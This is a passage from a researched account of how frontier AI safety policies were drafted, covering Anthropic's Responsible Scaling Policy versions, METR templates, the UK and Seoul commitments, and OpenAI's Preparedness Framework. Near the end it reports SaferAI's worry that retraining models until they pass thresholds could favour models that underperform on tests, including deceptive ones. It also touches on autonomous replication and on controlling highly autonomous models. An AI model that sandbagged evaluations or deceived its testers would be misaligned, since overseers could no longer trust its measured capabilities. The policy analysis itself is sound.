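Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. In its introduction, the company again referred to METR's framework and to government proposals, but replaced its thanks to ARC Evals with thanks to "the many external groups" that had given it guidance. The wording suggests that more people advised on this version than on the first, but the introduction does not name them.

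The change of wording matters because version 2.0 removed the threshold on which METR had advised, so autonomous replication no longer triggered stronger safeguards by itself. The new autonomy threshold concerned AI research and would be met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate progress. As an earlier checkpoint, the company would test whether a model could carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. It described this checkpoint as a step towards several worrying capabilities, such as autonomous replication.

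The range of task lengths from the first version remained, but the capability it had been meant to measure was no longer central. The acknowledgments do not show whether METR recommended, accepted or opposed the change.

Anthropic's policy lists the kinds of evidence behind its choice of capabilities: commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts, input from expert forecasters, public research, internal discussions, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A government agency's docket would contain the reports themselves and many of the letters it received. The policy gives only the categories, so outsiders can't compare the advice with the result.

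The policy included an email address where anyone working on AI risk evaluations or security standards could send suggestions. This invitation was more specific than the general welcome in version 1.0, but it did not create a public record of the suggestions.

Version 2.0 also has a section headed "Transparency and External Input", which mainly covers how Anthropic carries out the policy. The company promised to release key materials about the evaluation and deployment of its models, with sensitive information removed, and to seek outside experts' comments on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would already have adopted the thresholds used in those assessments by the time the experts commented.

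### An old argument in the third version

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic revised it four times by July. In the introduction to the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic does not thank outside advisers or refer to METR's framework. The main change is that the company no longer promises to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors do. It argues in the introduction that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

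ARC Evals had discussed the same problem in its September 2023 post. It suggested that developers could write some flexibility into their policies. A company might continue scaling if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

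The first version of Anthropic's policy contained a narrower exception. Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

The current version of Anthropic's policy is closer to ARC Evals' suggestion. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must discuss those competitors in a risk report and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But it does not have to exhaust other options first,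 and the policy has no equivalent of the special notice to state authorities.

The similarity is evidence that the drafters had access to the idea, since their main adviser had published it, but it is weak evidence that METR asked for the revision. Anthropic had more than two years to adopt the argument from the post, and any company in a competitive market would have found the problem hard to miss. The similarity also doesn't settle the dispute over whether Anthropic had given up its earlier commitment to pause.

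### External review of risk reports

Version 3.4 gives outsiders a formal role in judging Anthropic's risk reports, rather than in drafting the policy. The company publishes these reports every three to six months to explain the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. An external reviewer receives a private copy with few or no redactions and has 30 days to comment. The reviewer publishes an assessment of the evidence and reasoning, notes any disagreements, recommends ways to reduce risk, and evaluates whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

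This will leave a better public record than private advice, because a named reviewer's criticism will appear alongside the document it concerns. But Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and requires it only in limited circumstances. A full review is mandatory when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The trust can also request a review, which may be private.

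A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The wording of this threshold therefore helps determine when outsiders must review a report, but the policy does not provide for outside review of the wording itself.

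Anthropic changes the policy through an internal procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The trustees can object before adoption, but Anthropic need not publish their advice. Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect and records the differences in a change log, so people outside the company and the trust may first see a new provision on the day it applies. The first version of the policy had promised to note updates before implementing them.

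About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This reviewer, or the reviewer of a risk report, may find that a provision is unclear. Published criticism could then influence the next version, although the policy does not require Anthropic to respond to it.

### From advice to templates

METR also influences other companies through documents that anyone can use. ARC Evals provided sample language with its five components, including some guidance for developers who were not pushing the frontier. In *Common Elements*, which first appeared in August 2024, METR quotes the published policies at length, so a company drafting its first policy has plenty of wording to choose from.

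METR has since combined the two approaches in model texts. One of these, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is meant for less advanced developers. It notes that definitions of catastrophic risk vary, and gives one example: risks that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also used thousands of deaths but put the financial damage at hundreds of billions. A small company that adopted METR's example would therefore cover much smaller economic losses than Anthropic did.

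METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is for more advanced developers and is written from the point of view of an imaginary company. METR placed it in the public domain, so a real company can copy it without permission or credit. The August 2025 edition draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and, to a lesser extent, on *Common Elements*.

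Its sample thresholds are more precise than those in many company policies. For example, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive security problems that take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research threshold if it can complete realistic machine learning projects of at least eight hours with the same reliability, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

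METR also explains some of its choices. It leaves radiological weapons out of the threshold for chemical and biological weapons because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the main obstacle is obtaining the material. A company that adopts this provision can reuse METR's explanation of its scope, but it may not share METR's reasons. Its staff may copy the wording because it is convenient or because a lawyer says it is safe.

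METR revised the template on 18 November 2025 and published a side-by-side comparison of the August and November texts. The new edition takes account of California's SB 53 and has a section for a change log. A colour key shows which passages derive from the European code or the EU's AI Act, which derive from the California law, and which METR added as examples or good practice. After a list of points at which to test a model, METR includes a bracketed instruction to justify choosing them. A company that followed this instruction would record some of its reasons while drafting its policy.

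The comparison shows what changed, and the colour key shows which legal text, if any, a passage came from. Anthropic's redlines also show what changed in its own policy. Passages with no direct legal source all have the same colour, so the key doesn't show whether METR took them from a company's policy, a research paper or its own experience.

Wording becomes difficult to trace once such material is in circulation, as Magic's policy illustrates. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024. The policy lists autonomous replication and adaptation, ARC Evals' term, among its concerns. As METR quotes it, the passage on threats begins "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models". Anthropic's first policy had introduced its sources of risk with the same six opening words, followed by "two general sources".

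The similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show how the phrase reached Magic. Magic could have borrowed it directly from Anthropic, whose policy had been public for nine months, found similar language in ARC Evals' samples, or received it from an adviser who knew both texts.

Similar contents are even weaker evidence that METR helped a company write its policy. The policy of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, contains all nine of METR's common elements, while Magic's contains seven. G42 could have included all nine with METR's help or by reading the policies of larger companies.

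### Whether an adviser can judge the policy

METR helped Anthropic with its first policy and now compares later versions with other companies' policies. An obvious objection is that no organization can fairly judge a text it helped to write. METR also says it introduced the concept, so it would be criticizing its own idea if it found that the basic approach had failed, and it is partly reporting its own success when it finds that most companies' policies share certain elements.

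There is more reason for concern where METR also tests models. In version 1.0, Anthropic cited earlier work with the Alignment Research Center on autonomous capabilities as evidence that a model similar to Claude 2, its best at the time, was strictly below ASL-3. The same organization was advising on the test that would define ASL-3 in future. The two organizations also had personal ties through Karnofsky, who advised ARC Evals, helped frame its post and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

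Under Anthropic's current rules for reviewers of its risk reports, a reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in the company. The people who conduct the review, and anyone above them in their organization, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with one of its employees. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success do not depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. The rule on personal relationships might not cover an informal adviser, and the listed conflicts do not include having helped to draft the policy. Under these rules, an adviser could review how Anthropic applied a threshold that the adviser had suggested.

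METR's disclosures answer part of the objection. On its page of company policies, METR states that listing a document does not endorse its substance, and that METR's own example frameworks are not recommendations. The warning on the larger template also became blunter. In August 2025, METR wrote that the text did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. By November, it wrote that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the template in the absence of regulatory requirements.

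METR also criticized the general idea from the start. In 2023 it wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, that the science of dangerous-capability tests was very new, and that reliable tests might be impossible to build. This suggests that METR was not interested only in promoting its invention.

The disclosures are most convincing for *Common Elements*, because it quotes the policies and readers can check METR's descriptions against them. The objection has more force on whether Anthropic's thresholds are strict enough, or whether the company should have kept the replication test, because these are questions of judgment on which METR's past advice could influence its view. Readers can turn instead to assessors such as SaferAI, which scored all twelve policies, although an outsider may know less about why a company defined a threshold as it did.

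That knowledge makes METR a valuable source, even where its involvement makes its judgments less credible. Its staff may know which autonomy tests they proposed in 2023 and what the 50% figure was meant to measure. Readers can use the disclosures to decide how much approval to infer from METR's documents, but not to learn what it advised Anthropic to write. With Anthropic's agreement, METR could publish its comments on the drafts, or at least a list of the provisions it discussed and the dates. The EPA's logs of its early contacts with industry are a precedent.

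## The British government's request of 2023 and the Seoul commitments

In September 2023, the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in time for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Anthropic published its policy, which ARC Evals had advised on, that same month. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added a deadline. Much more of this outside input is public than of METR's private advice, although Donelan's request itself has not been published.

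### The nine areas

The request extended commitments the companies had already made to the White House. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a post that accompanied its reply to the British request, OpenAI noted that it had joined these commitments and said its reply covered progress on them. Microsoft also linked parts of its reply to its White House commitments.

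The British government asked for policies in nine areas. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the companion paper to the companies' replies, six of these came from the July commitments:

- testing models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (red teaming)
- sharing information with governments and users
- securing model weights
- letting outsiders report vulnerabilities
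- marking AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI

The government added misuse prevention, training data audits, and "responsible capability scaling", which covers most of what a frontier AI safety policy contains.

The companies' replies and the companion paper came out on 27 October. The UK Government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its page of replies also includes Inflection, a start-up that made a personal chatbot, so Inflection's reply probably arrived late. These are the same seven companies as in the White House announcement.

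The government has given two accounts of what the companies were answering. According to the press release, they were answering Donelan's request. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement made to Parliament on 9 November, describes them as responding to the companion paper. The dates favour the press release's account, since the paper and the replies appeared on the same day and OpenAI's reply is dated a day earlier. But the government says it collaborated with companies, academics and civil society throughout the paper's development, so some companies may have seen drafts. The paper could therefore have influenced the replies, and the companies could have helped write the guidance that readers would use to judge them.

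### Responsible capability scaling

The companion paper describes responsible capability scaling as a way to manage risk while a company makes its models more capable. It divides the work into seven practices:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing or deploying it, and keep monitoring them.
2. Set risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
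4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.
6. Share details of the process with governments and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability and outside verification.

The government wanted thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Most company policies don't meet this standard, as OpenAI's later use of "meaningful" shows. The paper also acknowledges that the science of testing is too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, so companies should weigh other evidence too.

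Because the public would bear much of the risk, the paper suggests that companies publish their thresholds and set them in consultation with outsiders, including governments. It also suggests that a company tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deploying that model.

None of this was binding. The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not recommending any particular combination of practices.

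The menu closely resembles the five components that ARC Evals had published a month earlier, and the two may have a common source. ARC Evals had cited a speech by Donelan in its post. Paul Christiano, whose ideas Anthropic credited, was on the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made on the day Anthropic's policy took effect. These links make it risky to credit the government whenever a company's policy matches its guidance, since both may have got the idea from the same people. Neither link shows that Christiano or ARC Evals worked on the companion paper.

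### OpenAI's reply of 26 October

In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) told the government that it was still developing a policy of this kind. The policy would describe how OpenAI tested and monitored its models, what protective actions it could take, and who would oversee the decisions. OpenAI planned to track risks in cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and was setting up a team called Preparedness to do so. It gave no thresholds and did not say when it would pause.

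The reply contains some evidence about the drafting. OpenAI already shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. The board had reviewed GPT-4, and OpenAI said it would use the lessons in designing the new policy, but did not say what they were. It noted that the board dealt with deployment and not with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, while the new policy was meant to cover the whole development process.

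OpenAI also explained why it would not call the document a responsible scaling policy. A model can become much more capable without a large increase in scale, for example because researchers find a better algorithm. OpenAI intended the policy to apply however the improvement came about, so it clearly covered small but unusually capable models.

OpenAI evidently edited its reply after choosing a new name for its planned policy, but left the October date unchanged. In the copy kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, OpenAI calls the policy the "Preparedness Framework". Researchers who assessed the reply within days called the policy the "Risk-Informed Development Policy", and OpenAI still uses that name in the accompanying post. A reader of the later copy would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had settled on the new name by October. The change is harmless, but OpenAI could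 make it because the reply was on its own website. An agency's docket would normally keep the letter as the company sent it.

The accompanying post lists the same four areas of risk under the old name, so OpenAI had almost certainly chosen them by October. The beta that OpenAI published on 18 December kept all four, along with the Preparedness team and the graded protective actions. The main addition was a scale from "low" to "critical". The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reported that the upper levels brought limits on deployment and further development.

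With its reply, OpenAI launched a competition for outside ideas about risks it might have missed. It offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and received hundreds of entries. Roughly 70% of entrants emphasized that its models could make malicious people more persuasive, but persuasion was already on OpenAI's list when the competition opened, so the entries can't explain why it was there. OpenAI later published the names and topics of nine winners, who had proposed threats such as causing a financial crisis or interfering with a patient's medication.

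### How assessors compared the replies

On 31 October, the day before the summit, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published a rapid review of the six replies then available. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues divided the government's paper into 42 practices and gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it.

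| Company | Score | A main reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Discussed user data where the government meant training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Was still preparing its scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Wrote little about sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Did poorly on securing weights and monitoring misuse |

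Each point is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the differences among the three companies in the middle mean very little. At least two people checked each score, but they judged what companies had written, so a company with good practices and a short reply would have scored badly. The reviewers thought Amazon's reply was brief.

Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. The other five companies answered the government's central question by describing plans, existing practices or someone else's plans. Meta's low score also reflects a disagreement about policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* noted that Meta argued that releasing models openly would improve safety, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind preferred to keep control of their models so that they could monitor use.

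Anthropic's mistake about data is weak evidence of what the request contained. A heading such as "data input controls and audits" is easier to misread than the companion paper, which repeatedly refers to training data. Anthropic may therefore have received little more than the nine headings, though it could also have received a full explanation and read it carelessly.

In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared the British guidance with Anthropic's policy in more detail. Its paper, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), counted 27 specific practices in the government's advice on scaling. Four researchers each picked the six they considered essential, and the group kept those that at least two had picked.

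They praised Anthropic for committing to pause and for requiring evidence that a risk had fallen, not just a list of steps to take. They criticized its limited provision for consulting governments and for outside checks, and found its thresholds too vague for experts to agree on whether a model had reached them.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues used the limits that regulators set for industrial disasters to make the thresholds more precise. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the limits in their sources ranged from a 1 in 10,000 chance per year to 1 in 10 billion. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse would be reached when AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would have to pose as much risk as everything else combined. One estimate puts the yearly chance of a biological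 attack on that scale, without AI, at more than 1 in 100. On that estimate, Anthropic would not have to apply its ASL-4 safeguards until the risk from AI was over 100 times the most lenient industrial limit.

A relative threshold also moves with its baseline. If other technology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI could add nearly another 10 percentage points without triggering ASL-4. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore recommended absolute limits.

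Anderson-Samways and colleagues' criticism of the moving baseline is convincing, but the limits they propose instead may not meet the government's own standard. Observers are much less likely to agree that a model has added a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe than that it has passed three tasks out of five. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that such small probabilities are hard to measure and call their figures tentative. They also added the limits themselves, since the British guidance sets no numbers.

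### The promise made in Seoul

In 2023 the British government asked companies to describe their policies, and most could answer without having a scaling policy. Sixteen companies made a firmer commitment at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France.

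In its framework, each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

They also covered parts of the drafting record. Companies agreed to:

- define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate
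- explain how they decided on the thresholds
- explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge whether the framework is adequate
- give their reasons publicly when their approach changes

A company that did all this thoroughly would leave a record with much of what a rulemaking docket contains. But a company can keep the promises while disclosing little. The phrase "if at all" allows it to report that no outsider takes part, and it can explain a threshold in a single sentence. It doesn't have to publish the advice it receives, including any it rejects.

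### Who met the deadline

The deadline was the Paris summit, which ended on 11 February 2025. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined the commitments after Seoul. The table combines the publication dates Zhu gives with the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR compiled soon after the Paris summit.

| Result | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by 11 February 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic |
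| Framework published on 17 February 2025 | None | NVIDIA |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original sixteen therefore met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not regard either as a framework for severe risks from frontier models. None of the eight companies in the last two rows is among the twelve developers that METR counted in December 2025.

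Several companies finished their frameworks just in time for the summit. In a link that METR recorded, the file name of Amazon's framework ends in "2-7-final-2-9". This suggests that Amazon considered a version final on 7 February but changed it again by the 9th, the day before the summit opened.

OpenAI did not need a new document for the Seoul commitments. On the day they were announced, OpenAI (2024) said that they matched steps it had already taken. Shortly before the Paris summit, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025) cited the company's December 2023 beta as part of its progress.

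Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check. Compliance with the duty to explain changes has been worse. xAI had agreed to explain its revisions but published no explanation for four of them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. Their letter called on the company to clarify its commitment, but they could do little more because the agreement was voluntary.

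### Which papers are public

The British guidance, the seven companies' replies and the Seoul text are all public. Each reply is identified by company, whereas the EPA's preambles usually do not identify the commenters they answer. Readers can compare a company's reply, such as OpenAI's, with its later policy to see which plans it kept.

No copy of the September 2023 request appears to be public. According to the press release, Donelan made the request, and the page of replies lists its subjects, but neither source gives its wording or exact date. Parliament put online another of Donelan's letters, sent to a House of Lords committee and published as Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, but companies have no similar practice of publishing their correspondence from ministers.

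The government's exchanges with companies while it wrote the guidance also appear to be unpublished. Formal talks with developers began on 4 September 2023, more than seven weeks before the paper appeared. The paper acknowledges help from companies but doesn't name them individually, so a reader can't tell whether any company asked for a practice, softened one or had one removed.

Companies also had a private forum to discuss their frameworks before the Paris deadline. The British AI Safety Institute and GovAI organized a conference for the signatories in Berkeley in November 2024, according to the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, DSIT said that the event was mainly for employees working to implement the commitments, and withheld the names of individuals. After a second request,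 DSIT named more than 40 outside organizations on the guest list, including METR, RAND, the Federation of American Scientists and the EU AI Office, and described the event as closed.

Both replies predate the conference, so they show who had an opportunity to influence the frameworks but not what anyone said. Someone could use the same law to ask for the 2023 request and the companies' comments on the guidance, but the department could withhold material under exemptions such as those for commercial interests and the development of government policy.

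### Whether the requests caused the policies

One view is that the companies would have written their policies anyway and the governments only set the date. Anthropic's case supports this, because the company published its policy in the same month as the British request, and the policy's tests and safety levels must have taken longer than a few weeks to prepare. Donelan's request almost certainly did not start the work. British ideas may still have influenced the text, since Anthropic acknowledged emerging proposals from British authorities.

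OpenAI's case mostly supports the same conclusion. Its joint safety board with Microsoft had already reviewed GPT-4, and in July it had committed to testing for severe risks. On 26 October it described a policy that it was already preparing. The summit probably explains the timing of that announcement. It may also have sped up the drafting, although OpenAI published the policy nearly seven weeks after the summit.

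For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the Seoul promise seems to have mattered more. All three answered the British request in 2023, including the question about responsible capability scaling, but none published a framework in the following year. All three published one between 3 and 9 February 2025. Nothing in their 2023 replies suggests that they already planned to publish around that time, as they must have if the deadline affected only the date. Microsoft had pointed to OpenAI's policy instead of promising its own.

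Other things besides the deadline changed between the two summits. By 2025 models were more capable, a company could copy from several published policies, and METR had catalogued their common parts. These changes would have made a framework easier to justify and write. They explain the timing less well than the deadline does, since they would not have led six companies to publish within nine days of one another.

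All twelve companies with a framework signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later. The promise may have caused some of the policies, but companies that already intended to publish had the least reason to refuse. Eight of the twenty signatories never published a framework that METR counted, so the promise was not enough by itself to make every company publish one.

The evidence that governments shaped the frameworks' contents is weaker. The Seoul commitments cover thresholds, safeguards, conditions for stopping and internal oversight, and most of the frameworks have these parts. But Anthropic's policy had them eight months before Seoul, and ARC Evals had recommended nearly all of them in September 2023. A company drafting its framework in January 2025 could have taken its outline from any of these sources, and the Seoul commitments would still explain why it was drafting one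 then.

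## OpenAI's beta framework and the feedback it asked for

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023, after describing the policy to the British government in October. The company invited outsiders to comment. It doesn't appear to have published any of the comments it received, but several commenters posted theirs online, so readers can compare them with version 2, which OpenAI issued on 15 April 2025.

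### A beta already in force

Although it was labelled a beta, the framework applied from the first day. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a summary page where OpenAI wrote that it was "adopting the initial version". The AGORA archive gives 18 December as the date OpenAI both proposed and enacted the framework. US agencies with good cause to skip a proposal can similarly issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards.

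The firm part of the beta was its rules about scores. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in the four areas it had listed in October, before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations. It could deploy a model only if every score after mitigation was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every score after mitigation was high or lower.

The tests behind the scores were much less finished, so the beta specified what to do with a critical model but not exactly how to establish that a model was critical. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and printed an illustrative scorecard with "X%" in place of results. One sample test would measure whether biologists with doctorates wrote better instructions for developing a dangerous agent when they had GPT as well as a search engine. Zvi reported that a biologist had dismissed the proposed tests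 as nonsense, which he thought a bit harsh because he didn't believe OpenAI meant anyone to run them yet.

OpenAI gave an email address for feedback, pf@openai.com, and wrote on the summary page that it was "instrumental that this work gets feedback from people outside OpenAI". The same sentence also mentions independent audits, so "this work" may have meant the testing as much as the text. OpenAI seems to have set no deadline, provided no list of questions and kept no public file of responses. The Treasury, by contrast, gave commenters a month and asked them to choose between particular numbers. Commenters on the beta could write at any time, but couldn't know which provisions the drafters were unsure about or when revision would begin. One reader who generally liked the beta said it was unclear whether OpenAI would use feedback well or was just good at seeming open to it.

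### A reason beside each threshold

The beta has sixteen thresholds, four for each area, and OpenAI printed a "Rationale for threshold" next to each. Anthropic had explained some of its choices in footnotes and an appendix, but less systematically.

Some of the entries are evidence of what OpenAI intended. The definition of low cyber risk does not mention finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI explained that it had left this out on purpose, because at that level the harm comes from building an exploit and using it against a target. A model counted as high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. OpenAI's reason was that creating even a weak novel threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences may not exist. A tester would therefore know that a novel threat's weakness was no reason to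 give the model a lower score.

In this column, OpenAI also explains why it classed a model that can solve open-ended machine learning problems as high autonomy but not critical. Such a model would speed up AI research immediately, but it would not yet have shown that it could keep improving itself over time, and limited access to computing power would still constrain it.

Other entries in the rationale column add little. OpenAI rated a model high for persuasion if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and the rationale was that such a model has a similar risk profile to that agent. Zvi found the term odd and wanted OpenAI to define it by how many people a model could persuade, of what, and under which conditions. For medium cyber risk, OpenAI gave the example of a model that more than halves the time an operator needs for key tasks. It explained why faster attacks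 are worse, but not why it had chosen a factor of two. The column also leaves out any alternatives that the drafters rejected and who suggested the wording they kept.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the column with one headed "Associated risk of severe harm". The new entries mostly describe the damage a capable model could do. For the high biological threshold, for example, OpenAI predicts more frequent attacks by terrorists using known agents. This is a reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the tools of 2021 as the baseline.

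### Evidence for and against each amendment

OpenAI also wrote down how it would change the beta. The procedure, which was entirely internal, worked as follows:

1. The Preparedness team, or any other team that thought a change necessary, made a case for it in a report.
2. The case had to contain the proposed new wording and a summary of the evidence for the change and against it.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff from across the company, assessed the case. Its chair sent it to the company's leadership with suggested next steps and a rationale, and copied in the board.
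4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive had chosen, made the decision.
5. The board could reverse it.

OpenAI's rule was unusual in requiring people who wanted an amendment to set out the evidence both for and against it before anyone else saw it. A federal agency must respond to opposing arguments, but it can usually wait for opponents to supply them.

OpenAI promised to document the reports and decisions and to make them visible to the board and within the company, with redactions where necessary. If it followed the rule when it wrote version 2, it should have a file with the proposed wording of each change, the evidence on both sides and the reasons for the decision. Outsiders can't check whether this file exists, but it would be a better record than many agencies keep of the period before a proposal.

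Outsiders could not start this procedure, so a comment sent to the feedback address would have led to an amendment only if a team inside OpenAI had taken it up. The leadership could also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so even a well-documented case might not be the basis of its decision.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework no longer requires a written case with evidence on both sides, and its change log does not mention the removal. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group will review proposed changes and make a recommendation, and OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI still commits to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning.

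### The comments that their authors published

SaferAI, the nonprofit that later scored twelve companies' policies, wrote the most orderly of the surviving comments. It submitted its assessment to OpenAI as feedback and posted it online. SaferAI began with what it considered improvements on Anthropic's policy. OpenAI aimed to test its models after every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase. OpenAI also planned safety drills, allowed the board to overrule the chief executive, and tried to forecast risks and find ones that nobody had yet identified.

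SaferAI then made ten suggestions. The first was to connect each capability threshold to an estimate of risk. Its example was an employee leaking a model and a terrorist using it to create a threat that kills 1% of the population. OpenAI could estimate the likelihood of each step using expert opinion and data on leaks at comparable software companies. SaferAI conceded that the first estimates would be very rough, but expected them to improve with each attempt, as it said they had in the nuclear industry.

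Its longest criticism concerned mitigations. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached the critical level, it might go back to the last saved copy and retrain it with different data until the model passes. The new model may still have most of the dangerous ability, because changes late in training tend to be shallow. Repeating this in each area may produce a model just below the threshold in all of them, which could be more dangerous than a model above the threshold in only one. The process could also favour models that do worse on tests than they would in use, including deceptive ones.

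Zvi went through the beta almost line by line. He was glad that it existed and that OpenAI had called it a beta, but he found it vague in several places and thought most of the critical thresholds were too high. He objected most strongly to a rule that would let OpenAI keep training a model that had reached the critical level if mitigations brought its score back down. He thought OpenAI should stop before a model could reach that level, since training such a model might itself be unsafe. He also wanted the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky decisions.

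Another reader posted six recommendations on an online forum:

- add levels based on a model's general intelligence to the thresholds for specific dangers
- describe which safeguards would be sufficient
- lower the high threshold for autonomy, or explain how OpenAI would control such a model when its own staff used it
- give a veto to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team
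- make specific commitments on the security of model weights
- hold drills more often than once a year, ideally every month

Someone replied that a veto could be counterproductive, because a company might choose a less cautious person for a post with veto power. Few of the surviving comments drew a published objection like this, and OpenAI's drafters would have needed to consider the objection.

A fourth reader welcomed the beta as good news for AI safety, but withdrew most of the praise a day later after looking more closely at the thresholds. This reader feared that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the critical level in any area, and hoped OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

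All four comments are by people who follow AI safety closely and chose to write in public, so they may differ from the feedback OpenAI received by email. An email from a virologist about a laboratory test, or from a company that wanted looser rules, would have left no public trace.

### SaferAI's suggestions in version 2

SaferAI's list is the easiest to trace because each request is specific enough to look for in OpenAI's second version. The table compares the two.

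| SaferAI's suggestion | Nearest provision in version 2 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the likelihood and severity of harm at each capability level | A threat model for each area and a description of the harm at each threshold, without probabilities | Partly |
| Appoint outsiders to the Safety Advisory Group | The group remains internal but may ask for outside opinions | No |
| Measure the company's safety culture | None | No |
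| Set up incident reporting with other AI developers | None | No |
| Lower most thresholds | A lower critical threshold for cyber, but not for biology | Partly |
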